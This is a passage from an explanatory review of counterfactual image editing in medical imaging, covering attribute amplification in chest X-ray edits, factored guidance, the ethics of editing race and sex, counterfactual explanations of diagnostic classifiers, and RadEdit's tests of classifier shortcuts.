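An unchanged AUC is weaker evidence that each patient's attributes stayed the same. AUC depends only on how patients rank against one another, so it wouldn't change if a sex edit made everyone look healthier by the same amount. In a second test, which could detect such a shift, the researchers edited 1,000 test images and passed them through a publicly available model that encodes disease, sex and race along separate directions. With hard labels, disease and sex edits visibly shifted the White patients' position along the race direction,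 but with soft labels it stayed close to that of the real images.

Soft labels don't prevent edits from exaggerating the edited attribute. After disease edits the disease AUC is 98.1%, so the predictor distinguishes images with and without disease more easily when they are edited than when they are real. The graph has only two values, "effusion" and "no effusion", and the hard target pushes edits towards an obvious version of either. Soft labels also reproduce the predictor's errors. If its effusion score depends partly on the X-ray view, keeping that score constant doesn't guarantee that the amount of fluid stays constant.

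A stricter test reverses the roles. Xia and colleagues trained new predictors on edited images alone and tested them on real X-rays.

| Training images | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 93.8% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Race edits, hard labels | 81.6% | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| Race edits, soft labels | 81.2% | 99.6% | 93.8% |
| Sex edits, hard labels | 75.4% | 79.6% | 89.8% |
| Sex edits, soft labels | 92.4% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
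| Disease edits, hard labels | 77.6% | 95.2% | 88.8% |
| Disease edits, soft labels | 91.8% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The hard-label sex edits scored 99.8% on the original sex predictor, but a predictor trained on them scored only 79.6% on real patients, below the 82.2% from edits made without fine-tuning. The model had probably learned to draw features that change a predictor's output without reproducing how men's and women's chests differ.

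Soft labels closed most of the gap for attributes that should have stayed the same. For the edited attribute, a gap of 12.6 points remained for race, 9.6 for sex and 4.2 for disease. The researchers describe closing the remaining gaps as an open problem, and they leave clinicians' assessment of the images to future work.

### Separate guidance for each group of attributes

Diffusion models can amplify a patient's attributes without fine-tuning. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates made with and without these attributes, including those that should stay the same. A guidance scale of 3 therefore strengthens the patient's apparent race and sex along with the requested effusion.

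*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, splits the attributes into two groups. The "changed" group contains the attribute that the user sets and anything downstream of it in the causal graph, and the "kept" group contains the rest. Each group has its own scale:

guided noise = ε(x, none) + s₁ × [ε(x, changed) − ε(x, none)] + s₂ × [ε(x, kept) − ε(x, none)]

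Here x is the noisy image and ε is the network's noise estimate. Each attribute has its own block of 32 numbers in the network's input, so the program can blank out one group of attributes and get an estimate from the other group alone. The method changes only how a trained model generates images, but the network must run three times per step instead of twice.

Suppose the estimate for one pixel is 0.30 with no attributes, 0.33 with only the requested effusion status and 0.31 with only the kept attributes. If the effects add up, ordinary guidance at a scale of 3 gives 0.30 + 3 × (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.42. With separate scales of s₁ = 3 for the effusion status and s₂ = 1.2 for the kept attributes, the result is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 0.402. The effusion status still contributes 0.09, but the contribution of the kept attributes falls from 0.03 to 0.012.

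In theory, the method generates images with probability proportional to p(image) × p(changed | image)^s₁ × p(kept | image)^s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the scales for the changed and kept attributes. This assumes that the two groups of attributes are independent given the noisy image. The paper advises putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, but they then share a scale, so the method helps least with the attributes that are hardest to separate.

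The MIMIC-CXR experiments used 1,500 test images, balanced by race. The table gives the AUC of the attribute predictors, with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1.2 for factored guidance.

| | Sex | Race | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 99.1% | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| do(effusion), no guidance | 94.6% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| do(effusion), ordinary guidance at 3 | 99.9% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| do(effusion), factored guidance | 95.2% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
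| do(sex), no guidance | 92.4% | 75.6% | 88.8% |
| do(sex), ordinary guidance at 3 | 99.9% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| do(sex), factored guidance | 100.0% | 74.5% | 89.4% |

Editing effusion with ordinary guidance raised the AUC for race by 15.5 points, compared with 1.0 point with factored guidance. The factored edits also showed the requested effusion status slightly more clearly, and reversing them restored the original image more accurately, with an average pixel error of 0.154, compared with 0.244 for ordinary guidance.

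These improvements are relative to edits without guidance, which are a poor baseline because they already weaken the signs of race. Factored guidance has largely replaced amplified signs of race with weakened ones. Compared with real X-rays, it leaves the race AUC about 7 points too low after effusion edits and 12 points too low after sex edits, though the comparison is rough because the edited images come from the balanced subset.

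Raising s₂ strengthens the kept attributes again, but no single value works for all of them. With s₁ = 2.5, a sex edit needs an s₂ of about 2 for the race AUC to match real images, but the effusion AUC is then 97.5%, compared with 93.8% for real images. Giving each attribute its own scale might help, and the paper demonstrates separate scales on photographs of faces. Researchers still have to choose the scales by trial and error.

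The paper also reports less amplification than the soft-label HVAE, but that comparison is unreliable. For the HVAE's sex edits, it lists a 5.7-point rise in attributes that should have stayed the same. That figure equals the HVAE's disease AUC (94.5%) minus that of the diffusion model's unguided edits (88.8%). Measured against real X-rays with its own predictor, the HVAE's rise was 0.3 points.

Amplification is easiest to see in the paper's mammograms, some of which show circular markers on the skin. When ordinary guidance was used to change breast density, extra markers appeared. Breast density does not affect whether skin markers are present, so the extra markers are errors.

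The flow that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues developed in 2025 uses neither fine-tuning nor guidance. When an edit was supposed to leave sex, race or disease unchanged, the AUC for that attribute differed from its value on real images by at most 1.2 points. This suggests that much of the amplification comes from the methods developers add to strengthen edits. When the edit targeted disease, the disease AUC differed by 2.3 points.

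### When other attributes follow the edit

Unrequested changes can also come from the attribute values chosen before the model generates an image. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* compares three ways of choosing these values on CheXpert. The first holds every other attribute fixed. The second resamples the others based on their statistical association with the new value. The third updates the attributes that the edited one affects in a causal graph, where age affects effusion and both affect lung volume.

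| | Others held fixed | Redrawn by association | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in age after an effusion edit | 3.5 years | 9.7 years | 3.8 years |
| Error in age after a lung-size edit | 3.7 years | 10.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Effusion status wrong after a lung-size edit | 32% | 56% | 31% |

In this collection, patients with an effusion are older on average than those without one (63.1 years against 58.7). When the second method removes an effusion, it draws a new age typical of patients without one. The two groups differ by only 4.4 years on average, so most of the error probably comes from replacing each patient's age with someone else's. In two example edits, the causal version changed almost nothing outside the lungs, while the association version also changed other parts of the chest.

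The last row shows that even a causal graph doesn't guarantee that an edit changes only its target. The graph has no arrow from lung size to effusion, but changing the lung size still altered the effusion status in nearly a third of images. Fluid hides the lower part of the lung on an X-ray, so the model may have no way to show a larger lung without removing some of the fluid.

Some developers let other attributes change along with the requested one. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a text-guided editor in which the user names only the attributes to change, and the model fills in the rest from the image and the request. The edits can reveal which attributes the model associates with one another. But unless someone specifies what should stay the same, nobody can tell whether a change in apparent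 age is an error or a finding.

The causal method relies on a graph of what causes what, and that graph may be wrong. In a test on coloured digits with known causes, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* reversed the arrows in the model's graph. The causal method then did no better than either of the other two methods on every edit.

Limiting the edit to one region, as Min and colleagues do, prevents unrequested changes outside that region but not inside it. The problem also extends beyond age, sex and race. Edits by RoentMod, another chest X-ray editor, can show an enlarged heart that nobody requested, and edits of brain MRI can change the volume of regions that should have stayed the same.

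### Observed errors and possible harms

Xia and colleagues measured this error on test images, where editing a healthy patient's sex also made the patient look healthier. Its effect on readers is an inference. A trainee who compared a healthy man's X-ray with the version edited to look female might conclude that women's lungs normally look clearer.

An auditor could also wrongly conclude that a diagnostic model is biased. Suppose she tries to edit only the patients' sex, and a classifier's effusion scores change. She would naturally suspect bias, even though the classifier may have responded correctly to an effusion that the edit enlarged. This harm is also inferred, because the amplification experiments did not include such an audit.

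Disease edits on CheXpert shifted apparent age by 9.7 years, but only when the program redrew age by association. Xia and colleagues included age in their graph but reported no amplification results for it, and none were reported for the MIMIC-CXR experiments with factored guidance. One inferred harm is that a map of the difference between the two X-rays would mix signs of age, such as a straighter aorta, with signs of the effusion, so someone using the map to learn what an effusion looks like couldn't tell them apart.

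When an edit exaggerates the signs of a patient's race, the change is harder to catch, because radiologists can barely read race from an X-ray. It could also teach a diagnostic model a false association. Suppose a developer has too few images of Black patients with an effusion and makes more by editing images of healthy Black patients. If the edits strengthen the signs of race, the most pronounced signs will appear mainly in images labelled "effusion", and a model may learn to treat them as evidence of disease. Unlike most shortcuts, this one would come from the editing model, so even a perfectly balanced set of X-rays would not prevent it.

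That chain of effects is an inference, but some of the damage to training has been observed. A disease predictor trained only on hard-label sex edits reached an AUC of 89.8% on real X-rays, compared with 94.0% when trained on soft-label edits. Developers normally mix edited images with real ones, which may reduce the effect.

### What it means to change sex or race

We can call a change "unrequested" only if we know what the request meant. The meaning is fairly clear for a request to remove an effusion, because doctors can drain the fluid and leave the rest of the patient much the same. A request such as do(race = White) treats race as something that can also be changed on its own. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that social categories such as race and gender often cannot be changed this way.

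Their argument starts from what any counterfactual requires. We have to decide what to hold fixed, change one thing, and follow the consequences. To change a person's race we first need an account of what race is, and they consider three:

- On the biological account, race is a set of inherited physical traits. A model could at least try to change those, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard this account as scientifically outdated and potentially harmful.
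- Sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change.
- Social constructivists hold that history, power and unequal treatment created racial categories. A model then cannot change a person's race while leaving her social circumstances as they were.

So the only account on which race can be switched by itself is the one they think we should reject. They add that people will disagree about which imagined world is closest to ours. For example, if the hospital recorded the 60-year-old woman with the effusion as Black, people may disagree about whether the counterfactual should keep her neighbourhood, her past access to doctors and the stage of illness at which she arrived. If those things are part of what race is, an edit can't change her race without changing them too, and it then alters much more than one attribute.

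Kasirzadeh and Smart cite other critics who go further. Kohler-Hausmann argues that counterfactual causal models are the wrong tool for detecting discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest that diagrams of what constitutes a social category may be needed instead.

The opposing view comes from research on counterfactual fairness. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues called a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. They answer the objection by saying that we can design experiments that change only one aspect of race, such as the race that others perceive. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because there is no agreed perception of race, so the problem of definition remains.

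*Counterfactuals for the Future* (2022) also calls the use of such categories in causal models a difficult technical and sociological problem, but argues that counterfactuals may have a role. A policy that assigns future treatment by race relies on predictions about people whose outcomes are not yet known, whereas a counterfactual analysis can start from unequal outcomes that have already happened. This defence applies only partly to edited scans, because the original X-ray is a real observation but the version with a different race is generated by the model.

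Medical imaging researchers can give a narrower reply. Xing and colleagues treat do(sex) and do(age) as questions about appearance, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues make every conclusion depend on the assumed graph. On this reading, do(race = White) is a request to alter an X-ray so that it resembles those of patients who reported being White, while leaving unchanged everything that race does not affect in the assumed graph. The request is coherent and doesn't require race to be biological.

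If we accept the narrower reply, the edited X-ray is no evidence of how the woman's illness or care would have gone had she been White, which is much of what people might want from the counterfactual. An audit that uses such edits can show that a classifier responds to features that accompany reported race in these X-rays, but it can't establish fairness in Kusner and colleagues' sense, because the woman might have reached the hospital earlier, with less fluid, if she had belonged to another group.

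A race edit can also change more than anatomy. The model learns from every difference between the X-rays of Black and White patients at one Boston hospital, which could include other illnesses or the X-ray machine used. The graph has a single arrow from race to the image, so the model treats all of these differences as effects of race. It still reproduces them incompletely, since a predictor trained on the soft-label race edits reached an AUC of only 81.2% on real X-rays.

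The choice of graph determines what counts as amplification. Xia and colleagues assume that race does not affect disease, so any change in the effusion after a race edit is an error. Someone who thinks unequal care makes people ill might draw an arrow from race to disease. A race edit could then correctly add or remove an effusion. Soft-label training would allow this change because the graph determines which attributes are protected.

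The objection is weaker for sex. Xia and colleagues call their attribute biological sex, and some of its effects on a chest X-ray are physical, such as differences in breast tissue and ribcage size. But sex, too, involves more than one feature. Someone has to decide whether a woman's X-ray edited to look male should also show a man's larger lungs, because this can't be determined from the original X-ray.

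## Explaining AI diagnoses and teaching image reading

Suppose a classifier gives the 60-year-old woman's X-ray a 90% probability of effusion, and her doctor wants to know why. One way to find out is to generate a counterfactual explanation, an edited version of the X-ray that the same classifier labels normal. The editing program is designed to change the classifier's output, so it doesn't need a causal graph or the woman's age or sex.

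### Searching for the edit

The program looks for the image x′ with the lowest total:

total = (f(x′) − target)² + a × distance(x, x′) + b × implausibility(x′)

Here x is the original X-ray, f is the classifier's probability of effusion, and the target is 0, for "no effusion". The weights a and b set the penalties for straying from the original and for not looking like a real X-ray. With both weights at 1, four invented candidates might score as follows:

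| Candidate | Classifier's output | Output term | Distance | Implausibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her X-ray, unchanged | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Her X-ray with a faint speckle | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Another patient's normal X-ray | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Her X-ray with the white area cleared | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The program selects the last candidate. The implausibility penalty prevents it from selecting the speckle. Such patterns, known as adversarial attacks, can change a network's output without changing anything a person would recognise. The distance penalty prevents the program from returning another person's chest X-ray.

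Not every method writes the penalties out like this. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, used an autoencoder that had learned only to rebuild chest X-rays, and moved its codes z in the direction that changes the classifier's output fastest:

z_λ = z + λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

D is the decoder, and the derivative measures how much the classifier's output would rise if each code increased slightly. A negative λ lowers the output. The decoder draws an X-ray for each of several values of λ, and these are joined into a short animation. The size of λ limits how far the edit moves from the original, and the decoder keeps out most implausible patterns because it has only learned to draw chests. Using too many codes scattered the edits into spots that didn't clearly alter the disease, while using too few made the ribs disappear. The researchers chose λ so that the output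 fell by 30% at one end of the animation and rose by 5% at the other, so the decision doesn't necessarily flip.

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, trained a GAN for each diagnosis instead. The user enters an X-ray and the classifier output they want, from 0 to 1, and a series of requests shows, for example, a heart growing gradually larger. Training penalises edits that miss the requested output, edits that a second network can tell from real X-rays, and edits that the model can't undo. An object detector also checks that pacemakers and other hardware are still present. This helped only partly. Where the original X-ray showed a pacemaker, the detector found one in 52% of the edits, compared with 40% when training used an ordinary pixel penalty. (The detector itself was only 80% accurate.)

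The output term, which penalizes edits that fail to change the classifier's decision, matters a great deal. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) started from CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that learn to turn normal X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and back without consulting a classifier. Its edits changed the classifier's decision in 38% of test images, and adding the output term raised this to 95%. Singla and colleagues found a similar gap for enlarged hearts, where CycleGAN changed the decision in 43% of cases and their own model in 91%. A convincing picture of a disease therefore often fails to explain the classifier's decision.

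### Where the classifier looked and what mattered there

The more common explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels with the most influence on the classifier's output. On the woman's X-ray, it would probably highlight the base of the lung. Her doctor would learn which area influenced the output, but not which features there mattered or what would have changed the result.

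Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged when it is more than half as wide as the chest. The heat maps that Singla and colleagues tested highlighted parts of the heart but not its border, and radiology residents couldn't see how to judge heart size from them. In an edited series of images, the border visibly moves. Mertes and colleagues describe a similar problem with pneumonia. Clear lung appears in the same places as cloudy lung, so heat maps for the two diagnoses can look alike.

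Some heat maps also depend little on the classifier. Cohen and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, which should quickly ruin any explanation of it. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed very similar even after a significant part of the network was random. A map made by subtracting the edited images from the unedited reconstruction changed fastest.

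However, edits were little better than heat maps at locating disease when Cohen and colleagues measured how well each map overlapped the area that experts had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. For effusion, the edits scored 0.16 and three kinds of heat map scored between 0.11 and 0.15, although the classifier had an AUC of 87%. For a collapsed lung, no method scored above 0.03. The classifier may have relied on something other than the collapse, or the experts' markings may have been wrong. Overlap may also be a poor measure of an explanation, because autoencoders with more codes scored higher but produced edits that made less visual sense.

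### Two studies of users

Singla and colleagues showed 12 radiology residents six chest X-rays, along with a classifier's decision about whether the heart was enlarged. For each X-ray, the residents saw the decision first with no explanation, then with a heat map, a CycleGAN video and a video from the new model, in random order. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood the decision. The average was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.31 with the heat map, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the new model. Only the new model was significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.018), but it was not significantly better than the heat map. The analysis treated the 72 ratings of each explanation as independent, although they came from only 12 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

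The paper reports that 57% of responses chose the new videos as the most helpful explanation, but its table gives an average of only 0.24 for that question.

A rating of this kind measures whether people feel they understand, and the residents' comments suggest that this can be far from actual understanding. When residents had seen no explanation, 23 of the 72 responses still justified a high rating, either because the decision was correct or because the resident assumed, without being told, that the AI compared the width of the heart with that of the chest, as they did.

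Mertes and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which participants had to predict whether the AI would diagnose pneumonia from each of 12 X-rays. They recruited 118 people online, only eight of whom had experience in health care, and showed each person either edited images or one of two kinds of heat map, LIME or LRP. People who saw the edits predicted the AI's decisions much more accurately than those who saw either kind of heat map, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They also better described what the AI responded to, which was cloudiness in the lungs, while participants with heat maps often mentioned the abdomen, spine or armpits.

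The prediction task, however, favoured the edits over the heat maps. An edit moves the image away from the AI's decision, so if the lungs became clearer, the AI must have classified the original as pneumonia. A participant could work this out without understanding anything else about the classifier. The heat maps gave no such clue because the researchers had left out the areas that counted against the decision. The participants' descriptions are therefore better evidence of understanding than their predictions.

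The group with edits trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group, which was much worse at predicting the AI's answers. The extra trust is hardly a success, because the AI was wrong on half of the 12 X-rays, although it was right on 92% of the full test set. Since the task was to predict the AI's answers, the study doesn't show whether edits help anyone diagnose pneumonia.

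Mertes and colleagues also warn that their edits may not suit experts. They trained the model to push the classifier's output for the opposite diagnosis toward 100%, although just over 50% would have been enough to change the diagnosis. This makes the edit easy for a layperson to see, but a radiologist might find it exaggerated.

### Explaining one black box with another

The central objection to generative explanations in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* is that they explain one black box with another. A user can't easily separate what the classifier responds to from what the generator has learned about scans. For example, when an edit changes the density of the lungs, the classifier may have been responding to density, or the generator may just have drawn the lungs that way.

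The edited X-rays in the study by Singla and colleagues may not show which features the classifier used. The team measured hearts before and after editing, found that they grew when the classifier's output rose, and concluded that the classifier relied on clinically relevant features. But their generator learned from real X-rays grouped by the classifier's output, and training rewarded edits that resembled the requested group. Because the classifier was fairly accurate, most X-rays with high outputs would show large hearts. The generator could therefore have learned to draw large hearts even if the classifier was responding partly to another feature that tends to appear with them.

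The residents' comments point to the same problem. In 17 responses, they mentioned changes in density or other features unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned a shortcut, but the generators are at least as likely a cause, because the CycleGAN videos drew the same number of such comments and CycleGAN did not use the classifier.

Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) warn in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* that edits are prone to irrelevant changes, particularly when the classifier is poorly calibrated. A classifier is poorly calibrated if, for example, it is right much less than 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%.

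The 2026 paper's alternative is to build the edit from the classifier's own evidence. It starts from an image that the classifier has called healthy:

1. In advance, a program called ReX takes each diseased image in a reference set and covers parts of it in many combinations, checking the classifier's answer each time. It keeps a small set of pixels that are enough to produce the diagnosis on their own and whose removal changes it.
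2. For the new image, the method finds the most similar diseased image in the reference set.
3. It marks out a small rectangle in the new image, at the place where the similar image had its abnormality. A clinician can choose another place.
4. It moves the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the brightness values that ReX found, consulting the classifier after each step.
5. If the answer doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the answer changes, it smooths the edges and stops.

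The same image always gives the same edit, and every change can be traced to pixels in a real scan. In one example, the classifier had missed a real tumour, and the edit showed how little the image had to change for the classifier to report one.

The researchers tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices from patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and on 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled healthy. On the MRI slices, the method changed the decision in 85% of cases within a strict limit on visible differences. GANterfactual also changed most of the decisions, but it altered the MRI slices so much that, measured pixel by pixel, every edit was further from its original than 99% of pairs of images in the collection are from each other. Its edits were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the GAN had learned one standard way to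 change the classifier's decision. On the skin photographs, the new method succeeded in 67% of cases under a strict limit, but the generative methods overtook it under a looser one.

This comparison favors the new method, which stops editing as soon as the decision changes, whereas GANterfactual is designed to make the new decision certain. The researchers also ran both generative methods with default settings. They haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the new edits useful.

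A stronger argument for keeping a generator is that unconstrained edits turn into adversarial attacks, which is why Cohen and colleagues use a decoder. A classifier trained only on real scans may respond erratically to a rectangle of altered pixels, and its response may reveal little about how it classifies patients' scans. The 2026 paper responds that an auditor wants to know if a meaningless smudge can produce a diagnosis of cancer. That seems right for an audit, but the method can't tell a doctor why the classifier found an effusion in the woman's X-ray, because it only edits images that the classifier called healthy.

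### When the explanation is right and the diagnosis is wrong

Now suppose the woman has no effusion, but soft tissue casts a pale shadow over the base of her lung and the classifier mistakes it for fluid. A faithful explanation removes the shadow, because the shadow caused the output. Her doctor then sees two images of the same chest, one with a white area low in the lung and one without, just as an effusion would look before and after treatment.

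The explanation is correct, but it doesn't show whether the white area is fluid. The program made it from the same X-ray and classifier, so it contains no new information about the woman. At most, it can give the doctor a reason to look more carefully at one place on the original X-ray.

This kind of error is harder to catch than a shortcut. If the edit changed only the metal marker in the corner, any radiologist would see that something was wrong, and developers could try to correct the shortcut by retraining. The explanation is much more persuasive when the classifier uses the right part of the image but misclassifies it. The realism penalty makes it more persuasive still, because the edited image looks like another X-ray of the patient.

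Cohen and colleagues tested whether edits help radiologists catch false alarms. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 positive predictions covering six findings. Half of the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each case once with three heat maps and once with the animated edit and a map made from it, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. With the edit, their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false alarms was 0.04 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57).

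The researchers had expected confidence in the false alarms to fall, as it should have if the edits had exposed the mistakes. They say the results raise concerns about overconfidence, though some of the labels may have been wrong. Both effects are tiny, and two radiologists are too few for a firm conclusion. The radiologists said the edits made them more confident that the model was using the correct feature, though one suspected it was using a shortcut, recognising a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it.

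Simpler explanations can also raise confidence more clearly than they improve accuracy. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which AI advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing the area behind the prediction. The explanation improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy overall. Radiologists became more confident, but their improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

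Researchers need to measure diagnoses instead of ratings to learn whether edited images help or mislead. The radiology society RSNA describes a suitable design, in which 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI. If such a study included edited images as one form of explanation and made some of the suggestions wrong, it could show whether doctors catch more or fewer of the AI's errors.

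### Teaching with edited X-rays

A teacher can avoid part of this problem by starting from an X-ray with a known diagnosis and asking for a patient counterfactual, since there is then no classifier mistake to explain. The student sees the same chest in several conditions and doesn't have to separate the signs of disease from the differences between two people.

Mohr and colleagues tried this with 26 medical students and 16 doctors, whom they recruited online. An HVAE within a causal model turned X-rays from MIMIC-CXR into versions of the same chest that were healthy, had pneumonia or had an effusion. The participants completed four tasks in about an hour:

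| Task | What participants did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Chose between two conditions for one X-ray | 61.9% in the first half |
| Counterfactual | Saw a real X-ray and chose which of two edits showed a named condition | 67.0% |
| Real or edited | Chose the real X-ray from a pair showing the same patient | 67.4% |
| Treatment | Judged whether an X-ray was real, then chose follow-up actions | 63.7% for the judgement |

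These scores, which the paper calls accuracy, measure how far participants moved a slider towards the correct one of two options, from 0 to 100. They aren't the share of correct answers. Someone who moved the slider to 67 on the correct side every time would score 67% without making a mistake, the same as someone who always moved it all the way and was right two times in three.

Participants scored 6.8% higher in the second half of the counterfactual task than in the first (p = .04). This is the study's main evidence of learning, and it is weak. The paper reports dozens of statistical tests, so one result just below .05 could well be due to chance. None of the changes it lists for individual pairs of conditions was significant. Participants could also have raised their scores by moving the slider more boldly, although their stated confidence didn't change. The task gave no feedback, which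 Mohr and colleagues recommend adding, so participants may simply have got used to the format.

The study also had no comparison group. Practising on ordinary X-rays of different patients might have produced the same improvement, or a larger one. The participants took no later test, so it's unknown whether they remembered what they learned. They didn't repeat the diagnosis task after practising with counterfactuals, so the study can't show that the practice made them better at reading real X-rays, which is the purpose of the teaching. The paper's conclusion that it provides "foundational evidence" for edited images as a training tool goes too far.

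In the second half of the diagnosis task, which mixed real and AI-generated images, participants scored higher on the real ones (p < .001) and were more confident about them. Mohr and colleagues suggest that the generated images lack subtle features of real disease. If so, when a student can't find the pneumonia in an edited X-ray, a teacher can't tell from the label whether the student missed it or the image doesn't show it.

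In the treatment task, participants chose from six actions, such as blood tests, more imaging, admission or medication. They then learned whether the X-ray was real or AI-generated and chose again. The number of actions they selected changed more for AI-generated images than for real ones (p < .001), but they were not significantly more likely to make any change (p = .28).

The interpretation of this result depends on whether participants knew the diagnosis, and the paper is inconsistent about that. According to its methods section they did not, but according to its results section they did. If they didn't know, learning that the image was artificial could reasonably have made them doubt what they had seen. The changes are harder to explain if they did know, because the diagnosis was the same before and after. The study did not assess whether the original or revised plans were clinically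 correct.

Mohr and colleagues speculate that practising doctors could also use the tool to refine a diagnosis by making counterfactual images of their own patients. The diagnosis would then no longer be known in advance, and the doctor could mistake the edited image for evidence.

### What clinicians wanted and feared

In *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges*, Morrison, Mathur and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight radiologists, four trainees and two medical students about a model that generates three-dimensional chest CT scans from text. Nine of them tried the model. Unlike counterfactual images, which are edited from a real patient's scan, these scans are generated entirely by the model.

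Most of the hopes were about teaching. A radiologist imagined typing in a list of obscure conditions and getting back illustrations for a lecture. Trainees wanted to see several variants of one disease, or diseases that look alike, side by side. One pointed out that a trainee may read more than 200 scans before seeing a particular abnormality. Others wanted reference images to check before an emergency shift, so that they would recognise a torn aorta the first time they saw one.

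Edited scans suit some of these wishes better. One trainee wanted to show patients how they would look after surgery, which requires the patient's own scan and a prediction of the outcome. Variants of a disease are also easier to compare when they are shown in the same chest.

Participants mainly feared learning something false. One radiologist asked for a particular kind of pneumonia and found that the model had added cancer in the bones. Mainly the more experienced participants noticed such errors, so the students who would learn most from these images are probably the least able to tell when one is wrong. One student who had asked for a torn aorta thought she might see one, then wondered whether she was only seeing what she wanted to see. With an edited scan, a student can at least compare it with the original and look for unrequested changes.

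Participants also worried that generated scans would take time away from real ones. One radiologist thought that generated scans could be useful to doctors who had already seen thousands of images, but that residents needed to develop their experience on real patients.

Several participants also wanted to use the model in clinical work. One radiologist suggested that generated images "can act as additional evidence" when explaining a diagnosis to other doctors. During the interview, a trainee described the fluid in a real patient's CT scan as a small effusion, entered that description into the model, and got back a scan with a very small one. The patient's effusion looked larger by comparison, so the trainee considered calling it mild instead, and welcomed the model as a more objective standard for such words. But the generated scan showed only what the model produces when someone types "small".

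## Testing and retraining diagnostic AI

A test on real X-rays shows how often a diagnostic model is right, but not which features it relies on. If most patients with a chest drain also have the disease it treats, a model that recognises only drains will score well. Edited images allow a more direct test. A researcher changes one feature of an X-ray, keeps everything else the same, and runs the model on both versions to see which outputs change.

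If a researcher edits a disease out of an image and the diagnostic model still detects it, the model was probably responding to something else in the image. If the researcher adds one disease and the score for an unrelated disease rises, the model may be treating the first disease as a sign of the second. Both conclusions depend on the quality of the edit, because changes the researcher didn't request can also affect the model's output.

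### Removing a pneumothorax but not the drain

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a drain. In CANDID-PTX, a public collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax. In *RadEdit* (2024), Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection, and it was right on 93.3% of the real test images. They then edited the pneumothorax out of X-rays and left the drain in. This produced 628 such images, compared with 16 in the real test set. The classifier was right on only 17.9% of the edited images, reporting a pneumothorax in about four out of five chests that should no longer have had one.

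RadEdit made these images using two masks because the image generator had learned the same link between drain and disease. When LANCE, an editor that uses only a prompt, removed the pneumothorax, it erased the drain too. RadEdit's edit mask covers the pneumothorax, and the program applies the prompt only there, at a guidance scale of 15. The keep mask covers the drain, which the program restores from the original after every denoising step. Everywhere else, the network can make small adjustments without a prompt so that the edges of the edit blend in. The method needs an outline of both the pneumothorax and the drain on every X-ray.

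The classifier might have failed because the edits were poor. To check this, the researchers ran the same images through a second model, which came from a different collection and had been trained to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it. It was right on 93.7% of the real images and 81.7% of the edited ones, so bad edits can explain only a small part of the first model's failure. The second model's 12-point drop in accuracy could come from traces of the pneumothorax that the editor left behind, or from a milder reliance on drains.

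The researchers ran the same check on a COVID-19 classifier. Its training images with COVID-19 all came from one collection and those without it from another. The classifier was right on 99.1% of real test images, but on only 5.5% of 2,774 images from which RadEdit had removed the signs of COVID-19. It had learned to tell the two collections apart. A classifier trained on positive and negative cases from the same collection scored about 25 points lower on the real images, at 74.4%, but much higher on the edited ones, at 76.0%.

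RadEdit can also test software that outlines the lungs. When the researchers added consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) to X-rays of healthy chests, the score for overlap with the correct outline fell from 97.4 to 85.9 for a model trained mostly on healthy people. For a model trained on more varied patients, it fell from 95.5 to 88.1. The test works because the edit doesn't change the correct outline. It wouldn't work for adding an enlarged heart, which moves the visible edge of the lung.

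### RoentMod

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an editor that needs neither masks nor extra training. They loaded the weights of RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, into Stable Diffusion's program for modifying existing images. The user enters an X-ray and a short prompt such as "right pleural effusion", and the edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

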